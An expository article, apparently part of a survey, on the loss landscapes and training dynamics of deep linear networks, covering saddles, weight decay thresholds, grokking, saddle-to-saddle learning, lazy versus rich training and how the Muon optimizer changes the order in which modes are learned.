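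To see how flat saddles affect training, Achour and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on random data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The networks left strict saddles quickly, but near non-strict ones they often spent many epochs (passes through the data) on a plateau that looked like the end of training. Because the researchers chose the starting points, the runs don't show how often ordinary training comes near such a saddle.

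### Why depth adds saddles but no bad minima

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, explain Kawaguchi's result geometrically. They split the loss into two steps: the weights determine a matrix, and the matrix determines the loss. They call a critical point pure if its matrix is already a critical point among all the matrices that the network can represent. Any other critical point is an artefact of writing the matrix as a product. (Their own word for these artefacts is "spurious", which has nothing to do with spurious local minima.)

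The saddle of the two-weight network is an artefact, because the loss as a function of the product vw has zero slope only at vw = 1. For M = diag(3, 1), the saddle at loss 4.5 is an artefact with two hidden units but pure with one. A network with two hidden units can represent every 2×2 matrix, and the squared error on that space has a single critical point, M itself, so all of the network's saddles are artefacts. A network with one hidden unit can represent only matrices of rank at most one, which form a curved set. The saddle at loss 4.5 represents diag(0, 1), which is a critical point within this set because small moves inside the set don't change the loss to first order.

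The artefacts cannot be local minima. For example, moving from the origin of the three-weight chain to (ε, ε, 0) keeps the product at zero and the loss at ½, but the slope along the third weight becomes −ε², so increasing that weight slightly lowers the loss. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there are points with loss below ½ arbitrarily close to the origin. This argument uses no second derivatives, so it works for both strict and non-strict saddles. Trager and colleagues prove that such a move exists at every critical point whose product has rank below k, unless the product already minimizes the loss over all matrices.

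It follows that for any smooth convex loss, a local minimum that isn't global must be pure. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can represent every matrix, and there are no bad local minima at any depth or for any smooth convex loss. With a bottleneck, many smooth convex losses do have bad local minima. Squared error has none because of special geometric properties of the set of low-rank matrices, so for narrow networks Kawaguchi's theorem depends on the choice of squared error.

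The same geometry determines how many separate pieces the global minima form. If the best product has rank k, there are 2ᵇ pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly k. The two-weight network has b = 1, so its minima form the two branches of the hyperbola. The three-weight chain has b = 2, and its surface abc = 1 has four pieces, one for each choice of signs with a positive product. If every hidden layer is wider than k, the global minima form a single connected set.

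### Downhill paths and a missing formula

In November 2026, Lejay and colleagues published another proof that deep linear networks have no spurious minima. It assumes only that no input is a linear combination of the others, so modes can have equal strength or be missing. It also constructs a path from every saddle down to a global minimum.

The proof uses the fact, from the previous section, that the product at a critical point equals PM, where P is a projection onto some of the output directions. Lejay and colleagues call the set of all such matrices, for every projection that the network's width allows, the critical thalweg, after the geographers' term for the line along the bottom of a valley. The path down stays on or near this set. It first rotates the kept directions towards the strongest modes and then gradually adds the missing ones. For diag(3, 1) with two hidden units, starting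 from the saddle that keeps only the weaker mode, the rotation lowers the loss from 4.5 to 0.5, as in Baldi and Hornik's proof. Adding the missing mode with weight t² then gives a loss of ½(1 − t²)², which falls to 0 at t = 1.

These are paths for the product matrix. To follow one, the weights may first have to move, at constant loss, to different factors with the same product. This is always possible when the product's rank is below k, because Trager and colleagues proved that the factorizations of such a matrix form a connected set.

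Lejay and colleagues also ran gradient descent on two-layer networks from random starts. They drew the inputs from four distributions (uniform, normal, Poisson and gamma), made the targets noisy copies of the inputs, and repeated each experiment 50 times. No run ended at a saddle. After 2,000 steps, the product was very close to the thalweg, the loss was still falling slowly, and the gradient had shrunk but not vanished.

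This agrees with the saddle-avoidance theorems but only modestly supports the idea that the thalweg guides training. Being on the thalweg means that the product is the best fit to M within the output directions in use, and a network may well reach that condition early for any target. The matrix sizes in the paper's description are also incompatible, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly as described.

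The theorems describe the product at every critical point, but Lejay and colleagues list finding a closed formula for the weight matrices themselves as an open problem. Achour and colleagues give a partial answer. After a change of basis in the hidden layers, each layer splits into a part that carries the kept modes and a leftover part. If the product has rank k, the leftover parts can be anything. If its rank is lower, the point is critical whenever two leftover parts are zero, as in the three-weight chain. Other points can be critical too, because nonzero matrices can multiply to zero, as diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) do. The survey by Wendin and Altafini has a section on parametrizing all critical points for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, so how much is still open depends partly on what counts as a closed formula.

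### Weight decay forces the layers into balance

In practice, training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The loss is then

F = ‖M − W_N⋯W₁‖² + m(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_N‖²),

where m sets the strength of the penalty. (The factor ½ is gone, to match the papers on this problem.) The loss no longer depends on the product alone, so the geometric argument above doesn't apply. On the other hand, the missing formula now exists. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, found every critical point in closed form, for any target, any widths and even a different penalty on each layer. They do require uncorrelated inputs, which the classification without weight decay does not.

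Weight decay makes the problem easier because it removes the leftover parts. At a critical point, the gradient with respect to each layer is zero. Multiply the equation for W_l on the right by W_lᵀ, and the equation for the next layer on the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ. The terms that come from the data are now identical, so the terms that come from the penalty must be equal too:

W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}.

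Without weight decay, the layers are balanced in this way only if they start balanced, but weight decay makes them balanced at every critical point. Balanced layers all have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. The only remaining freedom is to rotate the hidden units and, if several modes are equally strong, to rotate those modes among themselves.

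Each singular value s belongs to one mode of the target. If that mode has strength y, the network reproduces it with strength sᴺ, and its share of the loss is (y − sᴺ)² + Nms². Setting the derivative to zero gives

s²ᴺ⁻¹ − y sᴺ⁻¹ + ms = 0.

(With unequal penalties, the same equation holds after rescaling each layer.) One solution is s = 0, which drops the mode. For three or more layers there are also two positive solutions if m is small enough, none if m is too large, and a single double root at the threshold between the two cases. Chen and colleagues use these roots to sort all critical points into four types:

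- **Strict saddle:** the network keeps a weaker mode while dropping a stronger one, or some kept mode sits at its smaller root.
- **Non-strict saddle:** the network keeps the strongest modes, none of them at a smaller root, but at least one at a double root.
- **Global minimum:** the network keeps the strongest modes, all at their larger roots, and every singular value (including the zeros) minimizes its own share of the loss.
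- **Spurious local minimum:** the network keeps the strongest modes, all at their larger roots, but some singular value doesn't minimize its share.

A network with all weights at zero keeps no modes, so none of the saddle conditions applies. With three or more layers, the zero solution is therefore a local minimum for every positive m.

For the target diag(3, 1), three layers of two units and weight decay strength m = 0.2, there are three kinds of local minimum. The loss plus penalty is 10 with no modes kept, about 2.23 with only the stronger mode kept, and about 1.79 with both kept. Only the last is a global minimum, and the other two replace non-strict saddles that exist without weight decay. Near a non-strict saddle, the loss falls only as the cube of the distance, while the penalty rises as its square. For small enough moves, the penalty therefore rises by more than the loss falls, however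 small m is, so the path that led down from the saddle now rises at first.

Weight decay therefore removes non-strict saddles but can create local minima that are not global. Unless m lies exactly at the threshold of some mode, the landscape has no non-strict saddles, so the saddle-avoidance theorems imply that if gradient descent converges, it almost surely reaches a local minimum, which may be one of the non-global ones. Chen and colleagues add that, under a mild condition on the widths, a related result on this loss shows that convergence is fast near the minimum.

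### Three weights with a penalty

The theorem of Chen and colleagues sets aside the case where every layer is a single number, but a direct calculation gives the same answer. For a chain of three weights with target 1, the loss is

F(a, b, c) = (1 − abc)² + m(a² + b² + c²).

Setting the slope along a to zero and multiplying by a gives ma² = abc(1 − abc). The same equation holds for b² and c², so the three weights have equal size at every critical point. Unless they are all zero, their product must be positive. Up to flipping two signs, then, a = b = c = s with

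m = s − s⁴.

The right side rises from 0 to about 0.472 at s ≈ 0.630 and falls back to 0 at s = 1. The equation therefore has two solutions for every m below this maximum and none for any m above it.

The curvatures at such a point are 2s(4s³ − 1) along the diagonal and 4m in the two perpendicular directions. At the larger root, s³ exceeds ¼, so all three curvatures are positive and the point is a local minimum. At the smaller root, the diagonal curvature is negative and the point is a strict saddle. At the origin, all three curvatures equal 2m, so the zero solution is a local minimum throughout.

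Substituting m = s − s⁴ into the loss gives 1 + s³ − 2s⁶ at a nonzero critical point, while the loss at zero is 1. The nonzero minimum is therefore global when s³ is above ½, which means m is below about 0.397.

| Penalty m | Larger root | Loss there | Smaller root | Loss there | Global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.922 | 0.557 | 0.202 | 1.008 | nonzero |
| 0.3 | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.309 | 1.028 | nonzero |
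| 0.43 | 0.755 | 1.060 | 0.486 | 1.088 | zero |
| 0.5 | none | – | none | – | zero |

The nonzero minimum is spurious between 0.397 and 0.472, as in the third row, and the zero solution is spurious below 0.397. Three weights that start equal and positive reach the nonzero minimum only if they start above the smaller root. With m = 0.2, for example, weights that start at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) shrink to zero.

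With three layers and weak decay, this trap is tiny, because the smaller root is close to m and the barrier around the zero solution is only about m³ high. The trap is much wider in deeper networks. In a chain of ten weights with m = 0.01, the smaller root is about 0.56, so ten equal weights of 0.5 would all decay to zero even though a far better solution exists.

With two weights, by contrast, the loss (1 − vw)² + m(v² + w²) has no spurious minimum at any value of m. For m below 1, its nonzero critical points are at v² = w² = 1 − m, with v and w of the same sign. These points are global minima, and the origin is a strict saddle with curvature 2m − 2. For m ≥ 1, the origin is the only critical point and the global minimum. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that all two-layer networks with weight decay also have no spurious minima.

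### The thresholds as phase transitions

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study the same thresholds with the tools of statistical physics. They treat the penalty m like an external field and the trained network's singular values like the magnetization of a magnet. The transition is continuous with two layers and abrupt with three or more. With two layers and target 1, the product vw equals 1 − m and shrinks smoothly to zero as m approaches 1. With three layers and the same target, the global minimum jumps from a product of ½ to a product of 0 as m passes 0.397. A network can remain at the nonzero local minimum beyond that point, until the minimum disappears at m = 0.472, where its product is ¼.

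Their general formulas give the same two numbers for three layers and target 1. For a mode of strength y in an N-layer network, both thresholds are proportional to y raised to the power 2 − 2/N, so the minimum for a stronger mode persists under more weight decay. For the mode strengths that Ladewig and colleagues use in their three-layer simulations (0.95, 0.55 and 0.3), the corresponding minima vanish at m ≈ 0.441, 0.213 and 0.095. Raising the penalty therefore removes the modes one by one, starting with the weakest.

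The range in which the nonzero minimum exists but is not global widens with depth. For a target of 1, it runs from 0.397 to 0.472 with three layers and from about 0.101 to 0.290 with ten. As the number of layers N grows, the lower end approaches 1/N and the upper end approaches ¼.

These formulas are exact only if the main axes of the input data match the input directions of the modes. A finite sample of data never meets this condition exactly, but earlier simulations without it showed the same pattern of transitions.

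The network also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on the history of m. As m rises slowly, the network keeps a mode until the mode's nonzero minimum vanishes. If m then falls, noise-free gradient flow does not recover the mode, because the zero solution remains a local minimum at every positive m.

### Grokking as escape from a local minimum

Training in practice is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of the data. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that this noise eventually pushes a trapped network over the barrier. They offer this as a mechanism for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to do well on new data.

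Their main test network has three layers, ten units in each hidden layer and two modes of strength 0.9 and 0.8. They first measured the penalty at which the network loses each mode, changing the penalty in steps of 0.01. The table compares their measurements with the two thresholds, 0.472y^(4/3) and 0.397y^(4/3).

| Mode strength | Minimum vanishes (formula) | Measured transition | Equal loss (formula) |
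|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.411 | 0.42 | 0.345 |
| 0.8 | 0.351 | 0.36 | 0.295 |

The measured transitions lie within one step of the points where the minima vanish, and far from the points of equal loss. This agrees well with what the theory predicts for a network that loses modes as the penalty slowly rises. One appendix describes the penalty as rising and another as falling, but only a rising penalty fits these numbers.

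The evidence on grokking is weaker. Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network at a penalty of 0.32 from three kinds of starting weights. From random weights, it learned both modes in about 10 epochs. From weights that contained only the stronger mode, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, and the change was abrupt. From weights with neither mode, it needed more than 10,000 epochs. In a separate test with five learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time grew almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as expected for noise-driven escape over a barrier.

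According to the paper, the network escapes to the global minimum, which has both modes. But the penalty of 0.32 is above the weaker mode's equal-loss point of 0.295, so by the formula the global minimum keeps only the stronger mode, and the network would have jumped from a better minimum to a worse one. Solving the paper's equation also gives a barrier of about 0.028, not the stated 0.003. A caption gives the penalty as 0.03 instead of 0.32. At 0.03 the minimum with both modes would be global, but the barrier would be far smaller still. The paper's reference list also includes Wang and Jacot (2023), whose title refers to jumps in the opposite direction, "one-way jumps from high to low rank".

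Another experiment by Ersoy and Wiesner more closely resembled ordinary grokking. They trained on only 25 examples with a penalty of 0.0025, starting from a network that had learned just the stronger mode. Training and test error levelled off with a gap between them for about 1,500 epochs, then the test error dropped sharply towards the training error. In ordinary grokking, the network already fits its training data almost perfectly during the plateau, but this one did not.

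It is also unclear whether noise caused the escape. The stated batch size was 64, more than twice the number of training examples, so unless the batches repeated examples, every step used all the data and had no sampling noise. With such a weak penalty, the barrier is tiny, and the network may instead have been leaving a nearly flat region very slowly.

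## The order and speed of learning in linear networks

Without weight decay, every critical point of a linear network's squared-error loss is a saddle or a global minimum. The theorems list the saddles, but they don't show which ones training passes near, how long it stays near them, or which modes of the target the network fits first. Answering these questions requires solving the equations of gradient flow, which can be done by hand for some linear networks.

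### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a setting in which a two-layer network splits into separate two-weight networks, one for each mode. Suppose each mode of the target M has its own direction among the hidden units. The first layer carries the mode's input to that direction with strength a, and the second layer carries it on to the output with strength b. For a mode of strength s, gradient flow then gives

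da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the two-weight network, with s in place of the target 1. Let u = ab be the strength with which the network currently reproduces the mode. By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If the layers are balanced, so that a = b, then a² + b² = 2u and

u' = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a ceiling. Its solution from a starting value u₀ is

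u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2s, but from such a small value that the loss hardly moves. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

For M = diag(3, 1) and u₀ = 0.001, the stronger mode reaches half strength at t ≈ 1.33 and the weaker one at t ≈ 3.45.

| Time | Strength-3 mode | Strength-1 mode | Loss |
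|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

Apart from a logarithm, the learning time is proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- Training follows gradient flow on the squared error.
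- The initial weights already point along the singular directions of M, and each mode has a separate hidden direction.
- The two layers are balanced. (Without this the modes still evolve separately, but the formula is longer.)

The third assumption is impractical, because setting up such weights requires already knowing M's singular directions. From other starting points, the modes share hidden directions and compete for them. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights. Their network had 32 hidden units and learned 1,000 features for each of 32 items, using data generated from a branching tree. The simulated curves followed the formula closely, although competition between the modes delayed learning somewhat.

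### From one saddle to the next

Small random weights work because early training aligns them. Near zero, the error M − W₂W₁ is almost equal to M, so the weights obey a linear equation, and their components along a mode of strength s grow like e^(st). The strongest mode soon dominates. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) quantified this in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. If the initial weights are random with typical size ε, then when the components along the strongest mode have grown to about size 1, everything else is still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths.

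For diag(3, 1) this power is 2/3, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the rest has reached only about 10⁻⁴. For diag(3, 2.9) the power is 1/30, and with the same ε the rest has reached about 0.6. Reducing it to 0.01 would require ε = 10⁻⁶⁰. Modes of nearly equal strength therefore rise together at any realistic initialization.

Once the weights lie almost entirely along one mode, the network behaves as if it had a single hidden unit. Zhang and colleagues proved that weights of exactly rank one stay rank one under gradient flow. Training therefore moves toward the best solution a one-unit network can represent. For the target diag(3, 1), this solution is diag(3, 0), which has loss 0.5 and is a saddle in a network with a second hidden unit.

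Near this saddle the remaining error is about diag(0, 1), and the small leftover weights again obey a linear equation and now grow like e^t. After a plateau the network learns the second mode, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The proof covers the first separation, and Zhang and colleagues argue less formally that later ones work the same way.

Training from small weights avoids most of the listed saddles. For diag(3, 1), it passes near the saddles at loss 5 and 0.5 but not the one at 4.5, where the network has only the weaker mode. In the earlier example with ten modes, 637 subsets of modes gave saddles. Training passes near the saddles for at most five of these subsets, the ones that keep only the strongest modes.

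The plateaus are more distinct with smaller initial weights. A mode always takes about 2.2/s units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, but the wait before the rise grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀. If u₀ falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the two modes of diag(3, 1) reach half strength 4.4 units of time apart instead of 2.1.

Zhang and colleagues also used targets with three modes to test what changes the plateaus. Adding hidden units had little effect, as expected when the separation is between modes, not units. Making the modes' strengths more similar shortened the plateaus. When all three strengths were equal, only the initial plateau remained, and the network then learned all three modes at once.

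### Depth and the length of the wait

In a network with N layers, the same assumptions give

u' = N u^(2 − 2/N) (s − u).

If every layer starts with strength a₀ for the mode, each layer's strength a initially grows at the rate s·a^(N−1). With two layers this is exponential growth, and the escape from zero takes about ln(1/a₀)/s. With three or more layers it takes about

1 / ((N − 2) s a₀^(N−2)),

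so the wait becomes a power of 1/a₀ instead of a logarithm. The table gives the time for a mode of strength 1 to reach half strength.

| Layers | a₀ = 0.1 | a₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

This is the practical effect of the flat saddles in the previous section, which have no negative curvature to produce exponential growth.

Depth also makes the order more sensitive to the starting weights. In a two-layer network where the strength-1 mode starts at u₀ = 0.001, the strength-3 mode would have to start at about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to reach half strength at the same time. With three layers, a fivefold difference in the starting weight in each layer is enough to reverse the order. If the stronger mode starts with a₀ = 0.02 in each layer and the weaker one with 0.1, the weaker mode reaches half strength at time 9.1 and the stronger one at 16.5.

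Cohen and Razin derive a more general equation, which holds for networks of any depth with balanced layers and doesn't assume that the weights line up with the target. In their equation, the product of the layers moves fastest along directions where it is already large, and this effect strengthens with depth. Balance is a reasonable approximation when the initial weights are small, because the imbalance between layers stays constant during training and so becomes smaller relative to the weights as they grow.

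*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), lists four factors that strengthen the tendency to learn a few modes at a time: smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay.

Depth need not slow training as much as the table of waiting times suggests. The table uses the same small initial strength for every layer, so the initial product is much smaller with four layers than with two. When Saxe and colleagues held the initial product fixed instead, the number of training steps levelled off as layers were added. In continuous time, very deep networks even learn faster, but they also need a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the two effects cancel.

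They checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices, initial mode strengths of 0.001 and the best of 20 step sizes at each depth. The learning time did level off as depth increased. It also stayed constant with depth when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. It kept growing with independent Gaussian weights, even though they preserve lengths on average. The product of many Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks almost all the others towards zero, so the network learns very slowly along the shrunken directions.

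### Exponentially slow descent

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies a chain of k single weights, where the loss depends only on the product of the weights, as in (w₁w₂⋯w_k + 1)². This loss has no spurious local minima. But the paper proves that if the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the number of steps needed to get close to the minimum grows exponentially with k, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with k.

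The reason is that such numbers usually have a tiny product, typically around three millionths for 20 Gaussian weights. The slope along each weight is proportional to the product of all the others, so it is tiny too. Shamir shows that the slope stays tiny throughout a region around the starting point, so even an exponentially large step size does not help.

Starting every weight near 1 does not help with this loss either. The product of the weights starts positive but has to reach −1, so all the weights shrink together. As they fall below 1, their product quickly approaches zero, and training becomes very slow until one weight crosses zero. The weights then grow again and the loss drops quickly. In both cases, Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound on the training time, so gradient descent does eventually converge.

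These results apply to networks one unit wide. When the weights start near 1, the delay occurs only if the target is negative, but with random weights of mean 0 it occurs whatever the target's sign. Shamir also ran gradient descent on products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices, with the negative identity matrix as the target, and some of these experiments showed the same exponential growth. Du and Hu's theorem, however, guarantees polynomial time for sufficiently wide layers.

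An earlier construction shows that a series of saddles can cause exponential delays even when each saddle is strict. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a smooth function of d variables with 2ᵈ local minima, all equally low by symmetry. Gradient descent from a random point in a cube passes d saddles on its way to a minimum. It spends a constant factor longer at each saddle than at the one before, so the total time grows exponentially with d.

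The delays multiply because gradient descent shrinks the coordinate it will need to leave the next saddle while it is still leaving the current one. With the rates from a simpler example in the same paper, that coordinate halves at every step near the current saddle and later grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. Each step at the current saddle then adds about 1.7 steps at the next.

A little random noise solves the problem. Du and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with a version that adds a small random displacement whenever the gradient is nearly zero. The displacement has a fixed size, so each escape takes about the same time, and the total time is polynomial in d. Zuo later gave an example of exponentially slow escape with only two variables in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (2020), and also concluded that random noise solves the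 problem.

Under the mode equation, this kind of compounding doesn't occur in a two-layer linear network. While the network learns the strong mode, the weak mode grows at its own slower rate instead of shrinking. The weakest mode therefore determines the total time, which is roughly ln(1/u₀)/(2s), where s is that mode's strength, however many saddles come before it.

### Large initial weights remove the stages

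The mode equation assumed that a and b are equal. In general, gradient flow conserves c = a² − b², and since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4u², the equation becomes

u' = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u).

If c is zero, this is the logistic equation again. If |c| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and u approaches s at the rate |c| without a plateau. This rate doesn't depend on the mode's strength, so all modes are learned together.

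For example, start both modes of diag(3, 1) with a = √10 ≈ 3.16 and b = 0, so that c = 10. Each reaches half strength after about 0.07 units of time. For the weaker mode, a moves only from 3.16 to 3.18, and almost all of the learning happens in b, which rises from 0 to 0.31. (Large weights also make the surface more sharply curved, so training needs smaller steps, and the saving in steps is less than these times suggest.)

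Researchers call this lazy training, because the weights change little relative to their size and the hidden units keep responding to inputs much as they did at the start. In rich training, the hidden units reorganize around the task. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions that connect the two for two-layer linear networks in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. That multiple, the counterpart of c, sets the relative size of the layers. The network learns in S-shaped steps when it is near zero, and lazily when it is large, whether positive or negative.

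The layers don't have to differ in size for training to be lazy. Under gradient flow, the product W = W₂W₁ obeys

dW/dt = W₂W₂ᵀ(M − W) + (M − W)W₁ᵀW₁.

With many hidden units and large random weights, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ are close to multiples of the identity matrix and hardly change during training, so all the modes approach their targets at almost the same rate. Wendin and Altafini describe the same contrast for linear networks of any depth, with sequential learning when training starts near the origin and faster, simultaneous learning when it starts further away.

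Whether a very wide network is lazy depends on how the weights shrink as the width grows. Simon and colleagues explain that the usual rule, which scales weights by one over the square root of the width, makes very wide networks lazy, while scaling the last layer by one over the width keeps them rich. At a fixed width, scaling the output can also determine whether a network is lazy or rich. They reproduce an earlier experiment in which a network of 200 nonlinear units learned to imitate a network of three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the units' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

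The rank of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. The loss dropped exponentially at first, as in lazy training, but then went through plateaus and steep drops. The low rank confined training to a few modes, and others could be added only after the perturbation had grown. When the initial rank already matched the number of modes, the loss fell smoothly to zero. The final weights still had low rank, as in rich training, so a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that training is lazy.

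### Changing the optimizer

So far the update rule has been plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a recent optimizer known for fast training and used by the developers of the DeepSeek-V4 language model. Muon replaces all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient with 1, so the update keeps the gradient's singular directions but moves equally far along each. In practice, Muon does this approximately, and it first averages the gradient over recent steps.

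For the theory, Dragutinović and colleagues use spectral gradient descent, a simplified version with exact singular values and no averaging. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero with aligned weights, the strengths a and b of every unfinished mode now grow at rate 1. Hence a = b = t, and

u = min(t², s).

All modes follow the same curve until they reach their targets, so the weakest finishes first. The paper credits this result to Vasudeva and colleagues. For diag(3, 1), the weaker mode finishes at t = 1, when the product is diag(1, 1) and the loss is 2. The stronger mode finishes at t = √3 ≈ 1.73. The path never comes close to the saddle at loss 0.5, and it leaves the saddle at zero without delay because the update has a fixed size however small the gradient is.

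Because the step size is fixed, the optimizer still takes a full step when a mode is nearly complete and little error remains in its direction. In simulations, the mode's strength kept oscillating around its target, even with Muon's averaging added.

Adam, the usual default optimizer, may also lose the ordering, though it is harder to analyze. A common simplification of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, this simplified version has the same dynamics as spectral gradient descent.

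### Digits with a giveaway pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues then asked whether the order of learning affects what a nonlinear network comes to rely on. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to classify the image. They trained a small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon. Some test images had no added pixel, and others had the pixel for a different digit.

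The network trained with SGD relied on the shape for longer. Its accuracy on images without the pixel kept pace with its accuracy on ordinary test images until accuracy without the pixel peaked. With Muon, these accuracies diverged earlier, so the network was already using the pixel when its accuracy on pixel-free images peaked. At the end of training, when shape and pixel conflicted, the SGD network more often followed the shape, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. The SGD network still followed the shape more often when trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 10.

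The networks still represented the other cue. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both the shape and the pixel throughout training, with either optimizer. The difference was in how much each cue influenced the output.

The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the shape was the stronger feature, and SGD's bias toward strong features helped SGD. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better on images without the pixel because it learned the shape at the same time as the pixel. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the added pixel.

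This fits the linear theory, where strength determines what gradient descent learns first. It fits less well at the end of training, because both optimizers finish with the same product in the linear network but finished with different preferences here. The comparison across brightness levels also uses each network's peak accuracy on pixel-free images. Someone who did not know about the pixel would not have those images, so they could not tell when to stop training.

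Muon's even learning also helps when some of the data are rare. Dragutinović and colleagues cite work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which Muon learned common and rare classes more evenly, and work by Wang and colleagues in which it memorized biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies better than Adam did.

### Sharing what several tasks have in common

Their next experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations, loosely like a system that handles text, images and sound. The task was always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but each source had its own code for the numbers. Each source also had its own input layer, and each destination had its own output layer, with a shared 64 × 64 layer in between. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

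Both optimizers fitted the 14 training combinations almost perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had approximately rank 4, the minimum for the task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent mostly failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

The explanation comes from an earlier analysis by Saxe and colleagues of how paths through such a network compete. Under gradient descent, a component grows faster the more combinations use it. A representation shared by all the sources therefore outgrows separate solutions for each combination, and it fits the data before those solutions become large. Under spectral gradient descent, every component grows at the same speed, so the shared representation loses this advantage.

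This is a cleaner test than the one on digits because the network is linear and both runs reach nearly zero training loss. It also shows that the order of learning can affect the final answers when the data don't determine all of them.

### Attention heads that grow together

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use attention heads to select which earlier parts of a sequence to use. Dragutinović and colleagues analyzed linear attention, a simplified version. Their model receives examples of a linear rule, followed by a new input, and has to predict the output. Gradient descent from small weights trains the heads one after another, while spectral gradient descent trains them all at once.

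Here, directions in which the inputs have larger variance still finish earlier, but the gaps are much smaller than under gradient descent. For very long sequences, a direction with variance λ takes a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). For variances of 8 and 1, the finishing times therefore differ by a factor of 2, while under gradient descent the waits differ by a factor of 64 if the heads start equally large. In simulations with 20 heads and only two directions to learn, gradient descent used as many heads as the task required, while Muon activated all 20.

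To test the effect on generalization, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that advance by a fixed skip around a circle of eight numbers. The training data included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and they tested whether the model could also continue sequences with a skip of −2. The model trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2, although it had learned the skips in the training data. The same happened when they held out −1 instead, and when they used three or four heads per layer.

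SGD succeeded on the unseen skip when the model had only attention layers and was trained with squared error, but it failed when the heads had a smaller rank. Both optimizers failed when the loss was switched to cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), or when the model was given layer normalization (which rescales the activity in each layer) or ordinary feed-forward layers. Real transformers normally use all three, so this experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to have the same advantage in a language model.

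Training many heads at once cannot be the whole cause either, because Muon still failed when each layer had only one head. Adam also failed in the original setup, but it did better when the researchers switched on its weights gradually, head by head and row by row. That result depended strongly on the step size. Presenting the skips to Muon in stages did not help. This is some evidence that the order in which weights grow matters more than the order of the data.

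All these experiments were small and ran in minutes on one graphics processor. Dragutinović and colleagues also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so it isn't a practical alternative to Muon at that scale.

### How much of the order the landscape determines

For diag(3, 1) and two layers, the table compares three ways of training on the same landscape by the time at which each mode reaches half strength. The times cannot be compared between the two optimizers, but the order in which the modes reach half strength within each row can be.

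| Training | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, balanced start at u = 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Gradient flow, unbalanced start with c = 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Spectral gradient flow from near zero | 1.22 | 0.71 |

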